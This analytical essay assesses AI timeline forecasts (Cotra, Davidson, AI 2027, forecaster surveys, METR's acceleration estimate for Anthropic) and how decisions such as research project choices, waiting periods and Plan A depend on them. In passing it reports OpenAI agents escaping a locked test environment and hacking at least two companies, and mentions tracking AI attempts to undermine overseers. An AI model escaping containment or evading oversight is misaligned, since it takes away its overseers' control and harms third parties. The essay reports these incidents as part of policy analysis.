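Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, and so predicted the enormous build-out of data centres. They didn't account for training runs getting longer, so their forecasts of compute growth were somewhat too low. But about three quarters of the total gap between their forecasts and what happened, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from algorithmic efficiency.

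Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a general ability. She wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on this estimate than on any of her other main inputs. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more room for improvement remains.

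An error in a growth rate affects every year of the forecast. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, each tenfold increase takes 22 months. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes 12. If growth is constant, a compute level that takes 30 years to reach at the slower rate takes 16 at the faster one. Overestimating the required compute by a factor of 1,000 adds only 5.4 years, even at the slower rate.

Crox's rerun of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers gives 2030. This matches many current forecasts, but the prediction will be correct only if the milestone arrives around then. The original report's range was too narrow, since it gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised the report for using single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges, which would have shown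 how much those inputs mattered.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes many dated numbers so that its scenario could be checked later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario put its valuation at $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October. The increase took about six months instead of two, which by this rough calculation is a pace of one third.

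| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group's overall figure in February 2026 was about 65%, an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The group used categories because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, and it didn't want compute to dominate the grade.

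The grade for time horizons depended on what the group counted as its prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace of progress at 70% to 90% of what it had predicted. This grade was higher than its earlier one, but the increase may have come from changes in what the group graded rather than from faster progress. It dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these, for SWE-bench Verified, had been among the worst misses. It also stopped grading its prediction for the largest Chinese company's computing power because it lacked data.

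If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This method needs no theory of how AI improves, but it assumes that events will keep following the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed. In February the group also estimated that slower growth in compute and staff would delay the start of takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028, and superintelligence from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

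Political and social predictions did worse than most technical ones. In the scenario, China had brought its AI companies together under a national effort by mid-2026, but the group knows of no sign that this has happened. The leading American company in the scenario had secured itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, a standard the group doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI meets. The group made its biggest numerical error in predicting public concern about AI, which hardly rose in the survey it had chosen as a measure. But Chinese models were about seven months behind the leaders, close to the six months in the scenario.

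### An uplift estimate that moved

The hardest prediction to grade is how much AI speeds up software research. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* before METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, and it later lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. One of its members commented that the group now thinks the speedup in late 2025 was about what it had originally believed for early 2025.

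Suppose the scenario started with a speed-up of 1.1, but the actual speed-up at that time was 1.02. If the actual speed-up rises to 1.1 by the end of the year, AI's contribution has grown fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10. Measured against the scenario, however, progress is zero, because 1.1 is where the scenario began. The low grade for uplift therefore partly reflects a wrong starting point, and the group admits that "pace" does not naturally describe the result.

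METR's November assessment reported a twofold acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads this as several months ahead of *AI 2027*, in which AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. But METR's figure includes causes other than AI, and Lifland and colleagues estimate the acceleration from AI alone at 1.7 times. If their estimate applies to overall progress, and larger training runs supply a third of that progress, as Greenblatt assumes, then software research is about 2.05 times as fast, which is slightly ahead of the scenario.

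Time horizons lead to the opposite conclusion. In a typical simulation at the scenario's pace, AI could complete tasks of about three work-weeks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. In November the best public model had a horizon of 27 hours at 50% reliability. Unreleased models may do better, but the gap is very large. Either AI can speed up research a lot without handling such long tasks, or the estimated speed-up is too high. Redwood Research's timeline showed a similar mismatch, but this is weak confirmation because its author derived the timeline from *AI 2027*.

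### What forecasters expected for 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, began asking people to forecast the following year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
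| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

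Some forecasters answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had raised the best scores to 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. This made those two benchmarks easier for them to forecast. Still, the median forecast was close on most benchmarks, and its largest error was an underestimate on Cybench.

Revenue was nearly twice the forecast. The survey's starting value was partly out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters who explained their reasoning assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even if they had started from $6.4 billion, those growth rates would have given a forecast of $19 billion at most.

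Most of these forecasters worked in AI or had studied it, usually for no more than five years. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They were unusually optimistic about the pace of AI, but they still underestimated AI sales. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk from biological, chemical and nuclear misuse to "high", which they had given only a 30% chance.

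Over one year, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest. One reason is that people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. This is largely how Eli Lifland differs from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take decades. Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413 participants, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress. His rank is some evidence that he is good at predicting trends, but little evidence for his views on what happens after AI automates research.

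### Expert panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that both groups underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

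The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that human-level AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047. The definition requires a product on sale that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. This is a much higher bar than automating AI research, but the difference can't explain most of the 20-year gap between these dates and the AI Futures Project's.

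The panel's forecasts of AI's impact had risen somewhat since summer 2025. On a ten-point scale of historical importance, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9, the experts' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

When the panel's survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which nearly matched the year-end forecast. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours would take 1.4 more doublings, or about five months at the recent pace and ten at the older one.

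Forecasters who follow the data closely can also struggle to choose a trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra explains that after seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she abandoned her forecast of a 24-hour horizon at 50% reliability by the end of 2026 and guessed over 100 hours. She also calculated that extending the 2025 trend alone would have given 54 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is closest to her original forecast. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then, but it suggests the risk of revising a forecast too far after one surprising model.

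### A forecast of threefold acceleration

METR (2025), working with the same institute, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, matching that growth in two years would require it to grow a thousandfold a year.

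METR then asked what would change both groups' minds. When they supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their medians became 20.5% and 18%, which almost closed the gap between them. Neither group thought AI beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be very informative, since many already expected it by 2027. The groups disagreed much more about consequences. The experts' medians were above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%.

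These medians could easily have come out differently, because there were so few participants and some of them disagreed by factors of thousands. The question is also still open, since a two-year period that ends before 2029 could begin as late as the start of 2027, a few months from now. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic doesn't settle it, because it covers one company and uses 2024 and 2025 as its baseline, when progress was already faster than before.

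### Whether progress has accelerated

In its backtest, Epoch AI found clear acceleration on its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combined index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines fit all three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the current rate of progress can't be determined from these data.

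WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

Epoch AI found acceleration in programming and mathematics, which is evidence that reinforcement learning was the cause, rather than AI speeding up research. Reinforcement learning helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in those two fields, whereas faster research should eventually improve AI at most tasks. The timing also fits, since reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI was giving researchers very little help. But companies began letting models use much more computing power per answer at about the same time, and Epoch AI can't separate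 the effect of that change from the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Whether AI assistance caused it

The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in spring 2026 came later, when AI assistance was a more plausible cause. Todd also considered chance, a larger training run, and general skills at carrying out long jobs, which might make further progress easier. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large, and a company can't repeat an increase like that every few months.

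Todd also said in advance that Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% reliability should be about six hours if the model was as far ahead of trend as Anthropic's index suggested. METR's figure was 3 hours 6 minutes, about half that, which makes the jump look less exceptional. Another of Todd's indicators was the price of renting AI chips, which had risen 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% annually. Prices would rise if each chip could do more valuable work, but they would also rise if there were a surge in customers using coding agents.

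METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic gives the best evidence for AI assistance. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

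METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its acceleration is measurement error. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, so the wider comparison hides real progress. The comparison also bears on whether AI help caused the acceleration, because OpenAI's researchers use AI agents heavily too. If such help were driving progress, other companies should show a similar acceleration unless Anthropic's tools are much better.

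METR is confident that training compute was not the cause. Its figure of about 80% for AI's share is a judgement with substantial uncertainty, though, and it thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra nevertheless reads the report as showing that AI has already accelerated Anthropic's progress enough to cross the company's own threshold. Most of the evidence comes from well-specified tasks, on which better reinforcement learning and better research would produce similar results. Results on tasks that companies can't easily train for would distinguish the two more clearly.

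Anthropic says it redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping other developers, but publishing it might not settle the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are also very unsure how to combine it.

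## Using a forecast to make decisions

In 2026 the AI Futures Project's dates for automated research were about two decades earlier than the expert panel's date for human-level AI. People who have to choose a research project or draft a law can't wait for forecasters to agree. But most decisions depend on only part of a forecast, and which part varies with the decision.

| Decision | What matters most in the forecast |
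|---|---|
| How long a research project should take | The chance that the milestone arrives before the project ends |
| When to protect AI models against theft | The chance of early arrival |
| Whether to leave some safety research for AI to do | The speed of takeoff |
| Whether to wait for more evidence before acting | The length of the warning, compared with the time a response takes |

The median date is the right one to plan for only if being ready a year late is as bad as being ready a year early. If being a year late is nine times as bad, the best date to be ready is the one by which the milestone has a 1 in 10 chance of having arrived. In Eli Lifland's adjusted forecast from December 2025, that date was mid-2027 for the Automated Coder, five years before his median.

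Takeoff speed matters to anyone who plans to act after AI has automated coding. A government that intends to legislate at that point might have several years or a few months, and it can't tell which from the median date for the Automated Coder. Whether the warning is long enough depends on how long the response takes as well as on how fast the technology advances. Anthropic notes that the inspection regimes behind earlier arms treaties took decades to build. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives during 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a government that started work after METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic would have about a year at most.

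### A quick project and a slow one

Suppose a safety team can choose between a project that finishes in January 2030 and one that finishes in January 2035, and that each is worthless if the Automated Coder arrives first. The slow project must be worth this many times as much as the quick one:

Break-even ratio = chance of no Automated Coder by 2030 ÷ chance of no Automated Coder by 2035

The probabilities come from Brendan Halstead's August 2026 forecasts for the AI Futures Project. His model gives 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he adjusts to 60% and 80%. The table illustrates the choice and isn't advice about any real project. It shows each project's expected value as a share of what the project would be worth if it finished in time.

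| Assumptions | Quick project | Slow project | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Halstead's adjusted probabilities | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Adjusted, and late work keeps half its value | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| Adjusted, with a 1 in 4 chance that a slowdown delays the Automated Coder past 2035 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| Adjusted, and the quick team does a second three-year project | 0.66 | 0.20 | 3.3 |

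Halstead's adjustment changes the choice between a slow project and a quick one if the slow project is worth between two and three times as much. The threefold figure is approximate, because the remaining probability is only about a tenth and small errors in it change the ratio a lot. For example, "nearly 90%" could mean 88%, which would give a ratio of 2.5.

The assumption that late work is worthless affects the result even more. An Automated Coder can write software but may still choose experiments badly, and in most of Lifland's December runs superintelligence came more than three years after the Automated Coder. Safety research that finishes in that period could still be useful, and AI coders might help finish it sooner. If late work keeps half its value, a slow project is worth choosing if it is worth 20% more than the quick one. For other work, such as a plan for securing the first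 Automated Coder against theft, the assumption is about right, because the plan isn't much use after someone has stolen the coder.

The last row shows a drawback of the slower project that the simple comparison leaves out. The quick team is free again in 2030 and can start another project. If the chance of no Automated Coder falls steadily between 2030 and 2035, a second project of equal value that finishes in 2033 has about a 26% chance of being in time.

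### Short timelines, slow work or both

The main argument for concentrating on short timelines is that fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI arrives early. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued more generally in 2015 that extra work has diminishing returns and that more people will probably work on a risk as it gets closer. Suppose the field will have done 1,000 person-years of work if the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, and 10,000 if it arrives in 2040. If each doubling of total work adds the same value, an extra person-year adds ten times as much in the 2028 case. A 10% chance of arrival in 2028 would then deserve slightly more weight than a 90% chance of arrival in 2040.

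That argument assumes extra work would help in the early case. If the problem takes ten years of research no matter how many people work on it, a rushed project achieves nothing, and the person would do better to plan for a later date.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2014 that slower work, such as training people, building a field and choosing its direction, is worth most when it starts early, because its benefits come over many years. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so adding people later can't make up for a late start. But Ord thought that work on the details of a specific risk was usually better done near the time, when people understand the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to show the problems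 that researchers needed to study, whereas today's models show them constantly.

Ord's and Amodei's reasons are compatible with short timelines. Someone who expects the Automated Coder in 2040 has reason to pursue both the ten-year training programme and the experiments on current models, while someone who expects it in 2028 should probably keep only the experiments.

Mixing short-term and long-term plans suits a funder better than it suits one person. In AI policy, someone who expects AI within a few years might join a state legislature's staff or work with the current administration, while one who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Doing half of each may be worse than committing to either. A funder can pay for both, and diminishing returns favour doing so. If each doubling of spending on a project adds the same value, the best split is in proportion to each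 project's chance of finishing in time. With equally valuable quick and slow projects, three quarters of the money would go to the quick one under Halstead's model, and two thirds under his adjusted figures. The same adjustment could reverse a single team's choice, so a funder can tolerate much larger errors in the forecast than a team can.

### Triggers based on measured speed-up

A company or government can commit to act when a measurement crosses a threshold, rather than plan around a date. Anthropic's threshold, for example, is AI doubling the pace of progress. Kwa argues that the company would cross it late, because he estimates that it requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5, which would basically mean that AI did more than 90% of the coding. By then research could already be about five times as fast, counting growth in computing power.

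Kwa wrote in July 2026 that this could happen within a year or so, but his method now suggests an earlier date. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an uplift of 3.5 corresponds to about a 12-fold rise in code per person. The rise was 5.8-fold in the first quarter of 2026 and 8-fold in the second, and at that rate it would pass 12-fold in the last quarter. Lifland and colleagues' estimates of the speed-up lead to a similar date. AI's contribution rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in the autumn, doubling about every three months, and at that rate would reach the threshold of 1 around the end of the year. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. These dates are close together, but the uncertainty in METR's measurement alone could move the crossing by several months in either direction.

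Measurement also takes time, and METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment. If AI's contribution doubles every three months, a company with a speed-up of 2 at the start of such an assessment would have a speed-up of about 2.8 by the end. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 halves the contribution required, so it would give three more months of warning at the recent pace. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms, since METR's range for AI's contribution at Anthropic includes values well below 1.5.

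A trigger based on speed-up also doesn't measure whether people can still supervise the research. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and argue that no single one is enough. They would be especially worried if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-written research. Both could increase while the overall speed-up stayed below 2. They recommend that companies also record how researchers spend their time, which serious errors got past human review, and incidents in which an AI tried to undermine its overseers. They suggest confidential reports to government for commercially sensitive figures, such as the share of research spending spent on computing power.

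A trigger is only useful if someone has decided in advance how to respond to it. Anthropic writes that a credible plan for a pause has to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The company currently measures for itself how much AI speeds up its research and redacts most of the evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has passed the threshold it set.

### Building the means to slow down

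On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but they didn't ask for an immediate one.

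This proposal makes sense even if there is only a modest chance that AI will speed up its own development faster than people can handle, because the tools cost little compared with the damage they might prevent. OpenAI endorsed the effort for roughly this reason. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* adds that without groundwork, governments would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

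Companies have a reason not to slow down alone, because a pause by one company would mainly change which company was ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the build-up to the statement, including Anthropic's call in June for a coordinated pause mechanism and OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies. Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

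*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that pacing has an advantage over a pause, because a country that stops and then restarts may end up in a worse position. Leicht also complains that nobody has said what pacing means in practice, and expects policymakers to rush into a flawed version unless someone designs a better one first.

### A waiting period

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was OpenAI's escaped agents, which would be a reason for caution even if AI did no research. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits that democratic countries would agree on, and coordination with other governments.

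At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and limits on training AI whose abilities have advanced beyond its safeguards. The new element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which it could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

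A waiting period works by weakening the feedback. Researchers carry on with the previous model, so the rule costs them only the difference between the two. A rough calculation shows how that difference depends on the rate of improvement. Suppose AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and companies could otherwise use every improvement at once. With a wait, the speed-up falls to:

| Wait | AI's contribution doubles every 3 months | AI's contribution doubles every 12 months |
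|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.63 | 1.68 |
| 60 days | 1.44 | 1.62 |
| 90 days | 1.35 | 1.59 |

The rule therefore has the most effect when feedback is strongest, as Amodei wants. The wait has almost no effect if AI contributes little to research or improves slowly.

Two analyses use the AI Futures Model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay AI milestones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) finds that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because both use the same model.

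Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. As proposed, the rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small advances.

Gould and Bostock compare their result with Amodei's statement in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In their results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.1 to 2.6 days, with the lower figure for the longer wait. If the ratio stayed at 2.1, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, since the ratio falls as the wait gets longer.

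BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also put off the main training run for its next model from November to January. In Lifland's model, this six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, and the later run can use the results.

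### Objections to Amodei's plan

Many critics think the plan is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down a little. If AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, as he supposes, a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is 37 days, so even 84 may be too generous.

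Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the plan's premise that careful companies can make the risks very small, which he says Amodei asserts without argument. The value of a few months depends on that premise. Four months could matter a lot if alignment researchers are nearly finished, but Lifland doubts that they are even within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe.

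In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. His objection doesn't depend on any forecast, and it applies more to voluntary steps than to a law with outside evaluators.

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and also wants limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. The effect of such a limit depends much less on how strong the feedback is. Cutting experimental compute to a tenth makes research 2.8 times slower with Greenblatt's exponents and 4.9 times slower with the middle values in Kwa's model. In the AI Futures Model, the same cut makes experiments between 2.7 and 4.5 times slower. The main exception is a world in which plentiful AI labour can easily replace experiments. With σ at 2 and a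 thousandfold increase in labour, the cut would reduce output by only 3%. But the AI systems doing the research also run on chips, so a limit on all research computing would reduce their number as well.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a much more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin". In the scenario, the American government first concludes that it can't control the situation while the race continues.

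The plan requires cooperation with China because the delay is so long. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A ten-year delay would far exceed that lead, while a four-month delay would use up part of it. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and would pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek a deal. If China refused, he would continue as slowly as he could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

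Plan A assumes that, without intervention, AI speeding up its own research would bring superintelligence by about 2030. If self-improvement is too weak to sustain itself, progress would slow anyway when chips ran short, and the deal Plan A proposes would prevent less. If self-improvement can continue on a fixed number of chips, counting new chips wouldn't be enough, and inspectors would also have to limit research on algorithms. Plan A tries to slow that research, but critics doubt that this would stop a small laboratory from finding a far more efficient way to train AI. Gundlach found that better algorithms have mostly helped large training runs, which is some reassurance, although a completely new method might not follow the same pattern.

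A deal would also be hard to verify. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Life would not stay normal even if a deal succeeded. In the scenario described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

| Proposal | What it assumes about feedback |
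|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | AI might one day speed up its own development too much |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | The newest models already add a lot to research, and improve quickly |
| Limit on research computing | Very little, unless AI labour can replace experiments |
| Plan A | Unrestrained feedback would bring superintelligence by about 2030 |

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead make the AI Futures Project's forecasts and also wrote *AI 2040* with three others, so they aren't neutral judges of these assumptions. Readers therefore have a reason to check the plan against other people's models, such as Kwa's.

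### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's dates describe what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. The group considers this more informative than guessing how likely each kind of slowdown is. Such a forecast is useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, because it needs to know what would happen if it didn't. But a student choosing a degree needs to know how likely different outcomes actually are, taking into account the chance that governments intervene.

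The probability assuming no slowdown and the plain probability can differ a lot. The group's November forecast gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. If there is a 1 in 4 chance of a slowdown that pushes it past that date, the plain probability is 26% to 49%. Allowing for the same chance of a slowdown cut the break-even ratio in the project example from 2 to 1.4. Nobody has a well-supported estimate of that chance, but using the group's dates unchanged means assuming it is zero.

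A slowdown would also make the forecast hard to grade. If governments intervened in 2027 and the Automated Coder arrived in 2033, it might still have arrived in 2028 without the intervention, as forecast. Critics would have to estimate how much the intervention delayed AI, probably with a model much like the one they were testing. Forecasters could reduce this problem by also publishing an unconditional date, and by saying in advance how much each likely policy would move the original date. Lifland's estimates for the waiting period are an example.

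### Acting on a flawed model

titotal ended the technical critique of *AI 2027*'s timelines by warning people not to base major life decisions on such models. titotal recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, and warned against steps that would do serious harm if the forecast were badly wrong.

People who work on AI policy reply that someone who ignores a flawed forecast still acts on an assumption about the future, usually that things will carry on as before. Most people have done very little about AI, so a few who do too much may not be the bigger problem. The harm from acting on a forecast that turns out too early is also often modest. For example, a person who saves less or puts off having children for a few years can partly recover if AI takes longer. Where the best plans for early and late arrival are completely different, a plan that is robust to both may not exist.

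These replies are strong arguments against the idea that inaction is automatically safe. But they don't show that any particular forecast deserves trust, since anyone predicting a disaster could say that ignoring the prediction is a gamble. False alarms also do harm beyond the individual. If policy advocates repeatedly announce an emergency too early, people may ignore them when one comes.

How accurate a model has to be depends on the decision. Suppose preparing for early arrival costs $1,000 and saves $5,000 if AI does arrive early. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above 20%. The corrections to the *AI 2027* model cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%, so preparing is worthwhile with or without them. If preparing saved only $2,500, the chance would have to be above 40%, and the corrections would reverse the decision.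 titotal's warning therefore matters most for expensive, irreversible choices near the break-even point. It applies more to leaving a degree unfinished than to learning about AI policy in the evenings.

### Where simple and detailed models agree

Some decisions don't depend on which model is used. For example, a waiting period of two or three months on the newest models adds months to the timeline, not years. The AI Futures Model gives that result directly. In Kwa's model, even freezing AI's help at its starting level adds only about nine months, so withholding just the newest models must add less. A government that wants several extra years has to limit something else, such as chips, which strongly affect the speed of research in all these models.

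Better measurement is also worth paying for in every case. Uncertainty about present coding uplift can move the three-parameter model's date by more than two years. The uplift version of the AI Futures Model takes the same number as an input, and Kwa's model takes the share of research that AI has automated. A survey of how researchers divide their time would cost very little compared with what is at stake in the decisions that depend on it.

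Long projects should deliver useful results along the way. If the slow project in the earlier example could provide half its value in 2030 and the rest in 2035, its expected value would double under the model's probabilities and rise by half under Halstead's adjusted ones. This change helps under any forecast with a real chance of the Automated Coder arriving between those dates.

Kwa's model doesn't estimate how long people will have after AI automates coding. The AI Futures Model does, but its estimate depends on guesses about research taste. A company that plans to leave its hardest safety problems to automated researchers is relying on those guesses.
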